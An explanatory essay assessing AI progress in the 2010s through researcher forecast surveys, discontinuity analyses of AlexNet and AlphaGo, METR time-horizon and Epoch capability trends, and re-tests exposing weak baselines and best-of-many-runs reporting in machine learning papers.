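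AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", announced the results of the most recent survey. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, the survey team emailed 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 of the responses after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers now expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 18 years, compared with 45 in 2016. Eight years of that 27-year difference came from the passage of time, and the other 19 came from researchers moving their predicted date earlier.

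The sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. The results came out in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024 and so don't reflect what AI systems have done since then.

Falling response rates are another reason for caution. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that in 2023, people who had studied in Asia were only 84% as likely to reply as invitees in general. They expected HLMI sooner than others did, so correcting for their underrepresentation would make the forecast date slightly earlier. This bias could not account for the shift in forecasts since 2022.

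None of the surveys included a question asking researchers to look back and rate the 2010s. The median respondent in 2023 had spent only five years in their area, so had joined around 2018 (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, preprint of the same study). The change in forecasts mostly reflects the progress of the 2020s.

OpenAI built ChatGPT with three methods that were in use by 2018: the Transformer, pretraining on raw text, and training with human feedback. Researchers surveyed in 2019 knew about these methods and still forecast human-level intelligence for 2060. Either they had underrated the methods or they had not foreseen how much money and computing power companies would put into them. The surveys don't show which, but either way researchers had missed some of what the 2010s had made possible.

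### Doubts at the time

Many researchers thought in 2016 that outsiders overestimated the field. AI Impacts asked researchers what people most misunderstood about AI research, and 74 described a misunderstanding. Thirteen said that people underestimated how far away general intelligence was at the current rate of progress, and ten said that people overestimated what existing systems could do. Only two said that people overestimated the distance to strong AI. The respondents were volunteers answering an optional question, but their answers make it harder to believe that the whole profession was too optimistic.

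In January 2018, the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote that deep learning might be approaching a wall. He listed ten limits, including its need for large amounts of data, its poor transfer to new situations and its inability to distinguish causation from correlation. He wanted to keep deep learning as one tool among several and combine it with systems that manipulate explicit symbols and rules.

Marcus also quoted François Chollet, a Google engineer who created a popular library for building neural networks. Chollet had written a month earlier that deep learning had reached diminishing returns in 2016 and 2017 on the problems it had transformed, such as vision and speech. His view was reasonable for ImageNet, where ResNet had left little room for another large improvement.

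The idea of a wall was much less accurate as a forecast for the whole field. BERT appeared within the year, and GPT-2 soon made at least some progress on the transfer problem. Some of Marcus's other criticisms remained valid for longer, since GPT-2 still needed a huge amount of text and made elementary mistakes about the physical world.

In January 2020 the BBC ran an article about whether a new "AI winter" was coming, like the periods in the 1970s and late 1980s when disappointed funders withdrew from the field. Yoshua Bengio, whose group in Montreal had introduced attention, told the BBC that certain companies with an interest in doing so had somewhat overhyped AI's abilities during the 2010s.

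Bengio was criticising how companies had described the research, and could still have thought that the research itself had gone well. People who expected a slowdown or an AI winter at the end of the decade were wrong, even where they were right about the hype. In May 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model more than 100 times the size of GPT-2, and investment kept growing.

### What practitioners said later

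Recollections are a different kind of evidence. People looking back on the 2010s know which ideas succeeded, and interviewers mostly approach the people who had those ideas.

Jeff Dean called the period a "golden decade" in the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so the success of chatbots could not have influenced his judgement. He gave much of the credit to specialised processors and shared software as well as to new algorithms. As an insider, though, he was unlikely to call the period a disappointment.

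Andrej Karpathy, who joined OpenAI at its founding in 2015, was more critical in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He called the field's turn towards game playing after the Atari results a misstep, and said that the early OpenAI had made it too. His own project there tried to train agents to use websites with a keyboard and mouse. He now thinks it came far too early, because the agents lacked the knowledge that language models later acquired from text.

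That is a fair criticism of the belief that richer games would lead to general intelligence, but it is too harsh on the research itself, since the algorithm behind OpenAI Five later helped train ChatGPT. Karpathy also recalled being suspicious of games at the time. That memory is hard to check, though his website project shows that he was trying something else.

Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators and later OpenAI's chief scientist, gave Patel a more favourable account of the 2010s in November 2025. He described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, in which companies mostly applied a known recipe at a larger scale. He pointed out that AlexNet needed only two graphics cards and that the experiments behind the Transformer used no more than 64. If he is right, many of the ideas that companies spent money on in the 2020s came from the 2010s, and the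 earlier decade looks better in retrospect than its test scores suggest.

Sutskever had a reason to divide the period this way, because by 2025 he was running a company that was betting on new research over further scaling. His division is also too neat, since OpenAI Five already depended on enormous scale during the supposed age of research, and the reasoning models of the 2020s needed new training methods as well as more computing power. His point about the hardware is easier to verify. The 2017 Transformer needed only eight graphics cards to train, and its design has outlasted almost everything else from the decade.

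## Do the performance records show a sudden acceleration?

Two-thirds of the researchers surveyed in 2016 thought progress in their area had sped up. Test scores are a way to check that impression in fields that kept roughly the same test for several years. If deep learning caused a sudden acceleration, scores from about 2012 onwards should be well ahead of the earlier trend.

### How to measure a jump

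AI Impacts, the project behind the researcher surveys, has also looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. It calls them discontinuities and measures them in years of progress at the earlier rate:

jump = (new record − last record) / earlier gain per year − years since the last record

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a record that stood at 600 units and had been rising by two units a year. Five years later, a new invention takes it to 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump equals 95 years of progress at that rate.

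AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends. The project counts a jump as moderate if it is 10 to 100 years ahead of the earlier trend, and as large if it is further ahead. It needs at least two earlier records to establish a rate, and it calls a jump robust only if the new record clearly departs from an established trend. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, but the researchers had picked trends that seemed likely to have them, so jumps are probably rarer in technology as a whole. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive. The ratings of the best chess programs had no jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018.

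The size of a jump also depends on the scale used to measure it. Cutting an error rate from 50% to 49% is much easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%, although both are one percentage point. On a logarithmic scale, every halving of the error rate is the same size. The reciprocal of the error rate, which is the number of images a system labels per mistake, makes improvements at low error rates look even larger. Going from 20% to 10% adds five images per mistake, while going from 2% to 1% adds 50.

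### AlexNet on three scales

The best top-5 error in the ImageNet contest was 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 16.4% in 2012, not counting AlexNet's result with extra training data.

| Scale | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | Gain to 2011 | Gain to 2012 | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate (%) | 28.2 | 25.8 | 16.4 | 2.4 | 9.4 | 9.4 / 2.4 − 1 = 2.9 |
| Logarithm (base 2) of the error rate | 4.818 | 4.689 | 4.036 | 0.128 | 0.654 | 0.654 / 0.128 − 1 = 4.1 |
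| Images per mistake | 3.55 | 3.88 | 6.10 | 0.33 | 2.22 | 2.22 / 0.33 − 1 = 5.7 |

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* gives the same results, rounded to 3, 4 and 6 years. AlexNet was therefore not even a moderate discontinuity on any of the three scales.

That verdict is very fragile, because there were only two earlier contests. The earlier rate is based on a single gain of 2.4 points between them, and they differed in about a third of their categories. If the 2011 winner had scored 27.0% instead of 25.8%, the jump would have been about 8, 10 or 14 years, depending on the scale. With a score of 24.8%, it would have been at most about three years. AI Impacts itself calls the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous".

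The best error fell by 9% in 2011 and by 36% in 2012, the year of AlexNet. It then fell by an average of 36% a year until 2014, and by 47% in 2015. So 2012 looks more like the first year of a faster trend than a one-off leap. AI Impacts found similar changes of pace elsewhere. The Fairey Delta 2 aircraft was 19 years ahead of the trend when it broke the airspeed record in 1956, and the record then rose by about 129 miles per hour a year instead of 16.

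### A review of many tasks

ImageNet was the most famous case, so it was probably unusually dramatic. In January 2017, Sarah Constantin wrote a post on her blog, srconstantin, comparing progress across many tasks to see where deep learning had beaten the earlier trend.

| Task | Jump with deep learning? | Her evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | Yes | Accuracy on ImageNet rose sharply in 2012 |
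| Speech recognition | Yes | Progress on conversational speech had been levelling off before deep networks arrived in 2011 |
| Chess | No | Ratings had risen steadily without deep learning, and a deep-learning program of 2015 played at the level of the late 1990s |
| Go | No clear jump | AlphaGo was much stronger than earlier programs but used much more hardware and data |
| Atari games | Unclear | She had no earlier trend to compare with |
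| Translation | Unclear | Scores came from different tests and languages |
| Language tests | No | Scores had risen at about the same pace with and without deep learning |

Constantin originally wrote that progress in image recognition was slowing down as systems approached human accuracy. Readers pointed out that accuracy can't exceed 100%, so gains in percentage points have to shrink. She added a correction at the top of the post, and in a follow-up a month later she plotted the logarithm of the error for six image benchmarks. Progress continued on all of them, except possibly MNIST, and on some the trend was clearly a straight line. The ImageNet line was also roughly straight from 2010 to 2016, apart from the jump in 2012.

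Her doubts about translation came mainly from a lack of comparable scores. She had results for Arabic and Chinese from before neural translation, and results for French and German from after it. People rated Google's neural translations 60 to 87% better than its old ones, but she couldn't find a matching rise in BLEU. The English-to-French scores from 2014 to 2017 do show a gain, though a much smaller one than in image recognition.

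Constantin's account of language tests was fair at the time. Methods other than neural networks had the best results on analogy questions from a college entrance exam and on recognising paraphrases. Researchers had begun using neural networks for question answering in 2014, without any visible jump in performance. Constantin wondered whether deep learning was better suited to the senses, such as sight and hearing, than to concepts and symbols.

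Constantin had described the past correctly, but it was a poor guide to what came next. The Transformer appeared five months later, and BERT the following year. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that reading comprehension scores rose sharply after 2016, and that nobody could have predicted this from earlier progress in speech recognition. By 2018 language models were scoring above people on one reading test, though they were still useless for most practical tasks.

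Her conclusion about chess was also out of date by the end of the year, since AlphaZero beat Stockfish, the leading program, in December 2017. DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so it doesn't appear in the ratings that AI Impacts checked for jumps.

### How much of AlphaGo's lead came from hardware?

Constantin thought that in games "you get out what you put in", meaning that deep learning turned more computing power into better play, but performance did not clearly improve faster than the earlier trend. For Go, she drew on an analysis Brundage published the day before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol.

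DeepMind had tested AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware. The weakest versions had an Elo rating of about 2,200, and the strongest, with 280 graphics cards, were well above 3,000. A gap of 800 points means the stronger side wins about 99% of games, and here it separated an amateur from a professional. Going from one graphics card to 280 takes about eight doublings, so each doubling added about 100 points on average. That figure is rough because the number of ordinary processors also rose, from 48 to 1,920.

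With one graphics card, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, two of the best earlier programs, and the newest version of Zen may have matched it. The chart that made AlphaGo look far ahead on a single machine used a version with eight graphics cards, while Crazy Stone had none. Other Go programs were also improving quickly with neural networks, including one from Facebook that had gained two or three amateur ranks in a few months.

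Brundage concluded that AlphaGo's lead on equal hardware was probably real but much smaller than it appeared. He couldn't measure that lead because nobody had run Crazy Stone or Zen on a comparable cluster, and extra hardware might have helped them less. He also noted that AlphaGo beat all existing programs even with its tree search switched off, which suggests that its networks were an advance. The two changes to AlphaGo Zero's network in 2017 together added more than the roughly 800 Elo points separating AlphaGo's smallest and largest versions, so better methods could matter as much as hardware.

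People also disagree about whether AlphaGo arrived early. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in Go programs' strength and predicted that they would overtake the best players in four years, only a year too early. But some experts, including Rémi Coulom, the designer of Crazy Stone, had thought this was another decade away, and people at DeepMind cited such views as evidence that their success was sudden.

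Brundage objected that nobody had surveyed Go experts properly. When he asked the games researcher Michael Bowling in 2015, Bowling said it would take five years at most. But Yamashita was also somewhat lucky, because progress slowed after 2011 and the same method, applied a year before AlphaGo, would probably have given a later date. Brundage estimated that AlphaGo might have been a few years ahead of the reported trend. This is more believable than a full decade, since the reported trend came from small teams with modest hardware and DeepMind had neither constraint.

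A more careful answer would need ratings for many Go programs on equal hardware. Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress* quotes AI Impacts calling this a particularly important case to check, but it isn't among the project's 21 published case studies.

### Comparing the 2010s with the 2020s

ImageNet scores and Go ratings can't show whether progress was slower in the 2010s than in the 2020s, because systems from the two decades were mostly tested on different tasks. The best-known attempt to solve this problem comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It compares systems by the length of the tasks they can do, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person.

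As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, AI systems attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR then fits a curve to each system's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs to do the task, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the length of task at which the system succeeds half the time. With a horizon of one hour and β equal to 1, a system would succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

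The first version, published in March 2025, combined three sets of tasks, ranging from steps that take a person one second to research problems that take about eight hours. GPT-2, from 2019, could therefore go on the same chart as the models of 2025. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) gives horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

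In January 2026 METR (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and estimated the doubling times again:

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows by a factor of about 3.6 in a year, and one that doubles every 89 days grows by a factor of about 17. On this measure, AI has improved much faster since 2024 than it did in the years after GPT-2.

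GPT-2 is the only system from the 2010s on METR's chart, so the chart can't show how fast progress was during that decade. METR also didn't run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, because doing so would have required major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. The new trend since 2019 reuses their old scores. The measure also misses nearly everything the 2010s were known for in AI. AlexNet and AlphaGo couldn't do any of these software tasks, so their horizons would be zero, however much they advanced their own fields.

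The choice of scale matters here as much as it did for AlexNet. METR's chart shows every tenfold increase in task length as an equal step. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Much of the apparent progress between GPT-4 and o1 fell within the 2-to-30-minute range. This can't explain the growth since o1, which was already past that range.

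*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, because counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times could more than double or halve them. The doubling time could also change if METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, which would make the recorded times for those tasks too short, but this bias remains untested.

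Critics mostly object to what people infer from the chart. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, stresses that a 50% success rate is far from reliable and that all the tasks are software development. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, and finds that the tasks AI completes in real work are much shorter and have been growing more slowly. If he is right, the chart exaggerates how much practical ability has improved since the 2010s, though the gap between GPT-2 and current models would still be large.

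*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, came out on 20 November. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where success required judgement. METR's staff asked the models to design new tests for AI systems and found none of the designs useful.

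The Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, is a broader measure that combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. GPT-4 scores 126 points on it, and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 162. In the September 2026 version of the index, the best score rose by 6 points a year until the first reasoning model appeared in September 2024, and has risen by 14 points a year since.

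The index contains no systems from the 2010s. The current analysis starts in 2023, and the extended data in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) go back only to March 2022. That report tested four measures and found a clear acceleration in three: the index, METR's horizons and a collection of mathematics tests. It found none in the fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with only five attempts allowed. Those three lean towards programming and mathematics, which suit the way companies train reasoning models, so progress in other areas may have been slower.

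Growth may have sped up again since then. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

These measures provide little information about how fast AI improved during the 2010s, but they help explain why that decade might look slow now. When the pace more than doubles within a few years, earlier progress looks slow by comparison. By Epoch AI's measure, even 2023 already looks slow in this way, though hardly anyone thought so at the time.

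## How many of the reported improvements survived re-testing?

The main re-tests, from 2017 to 2021, ran old and new methods again under equal conditions. Many new methods did no better than carefully tuned older ones, but the largest advances of the decade held up well. Performance records alone show how quickly the best published scores improved, but not whether the methods that set them were better.

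### How a method can look better than it is

Researchers usually put far more effort into tuning their own method than the baseline they compare it with. Some run the baseline with default settings, or copy its score from an older paper. They may also introduce a new design together with more data or better training tricks, and credit the design with the whole gain. Because results vary by chance between training runs, they can also train the new method several times and report only the best run.

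Reporting only the best run has an effect that is easy to calculate. Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so identical settings give slightly different scores. If the scores follow a bell curve with an average of μ and a standard deviation of σ, the expected best score among n runs is

μ + c × σ,

where c depends only on n. If one run has a chance F(x) of scoring below x, all n runs have a chance F(x)ⁿ of doing so, and c comes from the average of that distribution. Suppose a method has an average accuracy of 80% and a standard deviation of one percentage point:

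| Runs | c | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 80.6% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 81.2% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 81.5% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 81.9% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 82.5% |

Suppose scores are normally distributed across runs, with a standard deviation of one point. A researcher who compares the best of ten runs of a new method with one run of an equally good baseline will, on average, find a false gain of 1.5 points. The new method will come out ahead 10 times in 11, because each of the 11 runs is equally likely to be the best. Even the best of 100 runs is on average only 2.5 points above the mean, so luck could not produce a gain of ten points. A poorly tuned baseline can produce an apparent gain of almost any size, because bad settings can ruin a good method.

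### Neglected baselines

Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, used the same automatic tuner to choose settings for the LSTM and for two newer designs that had beaten it. One was the recurrent highway network, which updates its memory several times per word. The other, called NAS, came from an automated search through thousands of designs. The tuner needed about 1,500 trials for one version of the LSTM.

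The researchers measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss per word. A perplexity of 60 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 60 equally likely next words, so lower is better. The table gives results on Penn Treebank, a small standard collection of text, for networks with 24 to 28 million weights.

| Design | Perplexity published in 2016 | Perplexity after equal tuning |
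|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM went from last to first. Its lead over NAS is small but probably real, since repeated runs varied by about 0.4 and Melis and colleagues considered a gap of 1.0 reliable. On a second collection, about twice as large, the LSTM won more clearly, with 65.9 against 69.8 for NAS and 75.6 for the highway network. On a third, which tested character prediction, the LSTM and the highway network were almost level and neither matched the record, perhaps because they had trained for only about a tenth as long.

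Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their set-up favoured the LSTM. But Merity and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models*, independently reached 57.3 on Penn Treebank with a standard LSTM. Retuning improved the LSTM by 10.7 points but the highway network by only 3.2, which suggests that the highway network's inventors had already tuned it well.

Progress in language modelling was nevertheless real. The perplexity of an LSTM with 24 million weights fell from 78.4 in 2014 to 58.3 in 2017. Most of the improvement came from better tuning and better protection against overfitting, although researchers had credited other causes. Using the same word vectors for input and output lowered perplexity by about five points on its own.

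It is less clear that recommender systems, which suggest products or films, improved at all. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, examined 18 neural methods presented at four leading conferences between 2015 and 2018. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Tuned simple methods, such as suggesting what similar users had liked, often beat six of those seven. The seventh beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear method.

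In one test, the researchers hid one item that each user had chosen and checked whether it appeared among a system's top five suggestions. On data from the review site Epinions, it did for 42% of users with a neural method, and for 54% when everyone was shown the same five most popular items. The 11 methods that the researchers couldn't reproduce may have been better, but the published code and data weren't enough for anyone to check.

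Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues also explain how weak baselines spread. Researchers often compared a new neural method only with earlier neural methods. If those had never beaten a well-tuned simple method, a series of papers could each report an improvement without any of the new methods beating the simple one.

Metric learning had a similar problem. It trains a network to place similar images close together, which is useful for image search and face recognition. Many papers claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a method from 2006. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, re-tested it and 13 other methods from 2006 to 2019 with the same network, 50 rounds of tuning for each method and ten final training runs. They measured how often the nearest image to a given picture showed the same kind of object:

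| Image collection | Contrastive loss (2006) | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 68.1% | 67.7% |
| Cars | 81.8% | 85.5% |
| Products | 73.1% | 76.2% |

The later methods raised scores by a few points at most, and on bird images the 2006 method had the highest average. Some of the earlier claims relied on comparisons with a poor version of the baseline. That version used only half as many pairs of images as there were images in each batch, so in a batch of 32 it would have used 16 of the 496 possible pairs. Most later papers copied its low scores instead of running the baseline themselves.

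A widely cited 2017 paper used a stronger network than its competitors. Before any metric learning, that network already scored 48.7% on bird images, compared with 41.1% for the competitors' network. Most metric-learning papers also had no separate data for tuning. Researchers checked accuracy on the test set at intervals during training and reported the highest figure, which amounts to choosing the best of many noisy scores.

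### Lucky runs and hidden details

Chance matters more in methods whose training is unstable, such as generative adversarial networks (GANs). *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared seven variants on four image collections. The researchers used the same network for every variant where possible, tried 100 random combinations of settings for each, and then retrained each variant's best version 50 times. They scored the results by Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much the features an image classifier extracts from generated images differ from those it extracts from real ones, so lower scores are better.

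With enough tuning, most variants reached similar scores, and a weaker variant could beat a stronger one if it was tuned more. Lucic and colleagues found no variant that consistently beat the 2014 GAN with its usual fix for weak gradients. However, one newer variant, the Wasserstein GAN, did better in their tests than that conclusion suggests. Its average score was better on celebrity faces (41.3 against 55.0, where lower is better) and on pictures of clothing (21.5 against 26.5), and at least as good on the other two collections.

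On CIFAR-10, the Wasserstein GAN averaged 55.2 (lower is better), while the 2014 version averaged 58.5 with a standard deviation of 1.9. The best of ten runs of the 2014 version would score about 55.6 on average (58.5 − 1.54 × 1.9). Choosing the best run for only one method could therefore hide nearly all of the difference between these two, or create a difference almost as large between two equally good methods.

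Reinforcement learning was noisier still, because a program's early random actions affect what it later learns from. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with identical settings. When they divided the runs into two groups of five, the average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. The researchers showed only one of the 126 ways to divide the runs, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), none of the deep reinforcement learning papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed, including their own, had used more than five runs, and some had reported only their top runs.

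The choice of implementation made even more difference. Henderson and colleagues ran three published versions of TRPO, an algorithm from 2015, on HalfCheetah with the same settings. The original code scored 1,939, a second version 834 and OpenAI's version 205. PPO, the newer algorithm that later trained OpenAI Five, scored 2,201. That was more than ten times the score of OpenAI's TRPO, the version used in the PPO paper. But it was only 14% higher than the original code's score, a difference well within the noise. On another simulated robot, OpenAI's TRPO did as well as PPO.

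Engstrom and colleagues later attributed most of PPO's advantage over TRPO to details of the code, as *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) recounts. PPO was still useful, but its early test scores gave little evidence of why it worked.

### Designs that got credit for better training

Training methods kept improving after 2015, and old networks can benefit too. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) retrained the 50-layer ResNet with newer forms of gradient descent and data augmentation, without changing its design or using extra data. The retrained network named the main object in 80.4% of ImageNet pictures with its first guess. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) had measured 78.3% for a standard 152-layer ResNet and 82.9% for the best network they tested. Better training therefore put the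 50-layer network ahead of one with three times as many layers, and almost halfway between that network's score and the best.

Researchers still used ResNet, published in 2015, as a standard baseline in 2021. If they compared its original score with that of a new design trained with the latest methods, part of the difference came from six years of improvements in training, not from the design.

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) put dozens of proposed changes to the Transformer into the same software and trained each version with the same data and settings. They tested each version on language understanding, summarising, answering questions and translation. Most of the changes brought no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were mostly minor changes, changes that made the network larger or slower, or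 changes that had been developed in the software used for the re-test.

Keeping the settings fixed may have put some of the new designs at a disadvantage. The researchers therefore tried 25 other configurations of one of them, the Universal Transformer. Only two did better than the first configuration, and the best lowered the loss from 2.40 to 2.27, still higher than the ordinary Transformer's 2.18. The researchers also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new code, and the six who replied all confirmed that it was correct.

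A few changes did clearly help. SwiGLU, which replaces the rectified linear units in each layer with a gated function, raised the language-understanding score from 71.7 to 76.0 with no loss of speed. Its inventor, Noam Shazeer, co-authored the re-test, but developers elsewhere have since made it a standard part of many language models.

Researchers were already discussing these problems during the boom. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) complained that papers often emphasised unnecessary changes to a network when the gains came from hyperparameter tuning. Authors would propose several changes at once without removing them one at a time to see which mattered. They also presented guesses as explanations. For example, the inventors of batch normalisation offered an untested theory of why it worked, which others repeated as fact.

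Lipton and Steinhardt speculated that the causes included reviewers' preference for technical novelty, a shortage of experienced reviewers in a fast-growing field, and rewards for short-term success. They admitted to some of the same faults in their own papers. They also thought the field's standards of reproducibility were far higher than ten years earlier.

### ImageNet with new pictures

By 2019 researchers had been developing networks on the same ImageNet pictures for almost ten years. Even if every comparison had been fair, they might collectively have adapted their designs to those pictures over time. If so, the newest networks should lose most of their lead over older ones when tested on new pictures.

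Recht and colleagues tested this by collecting 10,000 new pictures in the same way as the originals. They took pictures of around the same period from the photo-sharing site Flickr and had online workers check them using the original instructions. The table shows the share of pictures that each network got right on its first guess.

| Network | Original pictures | New pictures | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
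| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ResNet, 152 layers | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| NASNet, large version | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 |
| PNASNet, large version | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

Every network did worse, but the order hardly changed. Across all the networks, the new accuracy was close to

new = 1.11 × original − 20.2,

with both accuracies in per cent. Because 1.11 is greater than 1, each point gained on the original pictures was worth slightly more on the new ones. PNASNet's lead over AlexNet grew from 26.4 points to 28.2. The same happened on CIFAR-10, where each point on the original test was worth about 1.7 points on a new one.

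Later networks lost slightly less accuracy on the new pictures than earlier ones did, whereas they should have lost the most if the field had adapted its designs to the old pictures. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were a little harder, and they could recover almost the original scores by keeping only the easiest pictures they had collected. The drop is still worrying for anyone who wants to use these networks, because a slight change in how people select pictures lowered top-5 accuracy by as much as the field had raised it in about five years.

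The new test set could show whether models had adapted to the old pictures, but not whether ResNet beat AlexNet because of its design or because of better training. It also did not re-test AlexNet's win over hand-designed features, because the researchers' own version of the older method scored far below the published result.

Small leads held up less reliably than large ones. PNASNet was 0.4 percentage points more accurate than the large NASNet on the original images, but the two were level on the new ones, where the margin of error is about one point.

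Differences in the size of the gains and the quality of the baselines explain much of the disagreement between the re-tests. AlexNet won by about ten percentage points against teams that had tuned their own methods, and residual connections and attention brought clear gains in comparisons that changed little else. Most of the gains that disappeared were much smaller or depended on a poorly tuned baseline.

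Most of the individual methods in these re-tests did not clearly beat a well-tuned predecessor. But the re-tests aren't a random sample of the decade's research, since people tend to re-test results they already doubt, and a re-test that overturns earlier claims is easier to publish. A field can also make steady progress when most of its papers contribute nothing, as long as researchers keep using the few ideas that work. Image recognition and language modelling progressed this way, but there is much less evidence that the later methods in metric learning and recommender systems added up to real progress.

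### Have researchers stopped using weak baselines?

Studies from 2026 suggest that the problem persists. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the Transformer re-test with 19 mostly newer modifications and a language model of 1.2 billion weights. They trained the unmodified model three times to measure how much results varied between runs, and scored every version on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning.

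Six modifications scored more than two standard deviations above the unmodified model. But with 19 comparisons, some are likely to look good by chance. A standard correction multiplies each p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the modification had no effect, by the number of comparisons. Only two improvements remained statistically significant after this correction, with gains of 0.9 and 0.7 percentage points, and one of these failed to train in a larger model with 3 billion weights. Five modifications were clearly worse than the unmodified model, one of them by 16 points.

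Softpick, the other survivor, may not be a real improvement. Zhao and colleagues compared three runs with it to three without it and got a p-value of 0.0053, but the same correction would raise that to about 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. However, they did not tune the settings for each modification, so a few of those that failed might have done better with tuning.

Weak baselines are also common in graph learning, which deals with networks of connections such as molecules or social links. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 papers. In 67% of the papers, at least one method had a significantly lower score than in an earlier paper. That figure probably overstates the problem. A paper with many results has many chances to include a low one, some scores may come from slightly different tests, and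 any difference counted as significant when neither paper gave a margin of error. The problem was less common on a group of data sets with a public list of the best scores, where researchers could easily look up a strong baseline.

Deep learning has meanwhile spread to other sciences, where reviewers may know less about tuning. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, took 36 prediction tasks from recent papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. They asked Claude Opus 5, an AI model, to build a reasonable baseline for each one, and measured its strength as

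(baseline score − trivial score) / (deep learning score − trivial score),

where the trivial score comes from a fixed guess, such as always choosing the most common answer. If the trivial score is 50, the published network scores 90 and the baseline 88, the strength is 38/40, or 95%.

The median strength was 95.5%, and on 12 of the 36 tasks the baseline matched or beat the published network. Not all of these baselines were simple, since 47 of the 157 programs that produced a score used a neural-network library. The AI model also had access to the published score for most tasks, though not to the test answers. But it wrote each program in a single attempt, and the program had to finish within 30 minutes without a graphics card or pretrained weights, so authors and reviewers could now run such a check with little time and computing power.

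## What did the claims of human-level performance measure?

Most re-tests compared neural networks with one another. From 2015 researchers also compared them with people, and several teams reported human parity, meaning that a system scored as well as people on a specific test. Four of these claims became well known, and each depended on which people the system was compared with and what counted as a correct answer.

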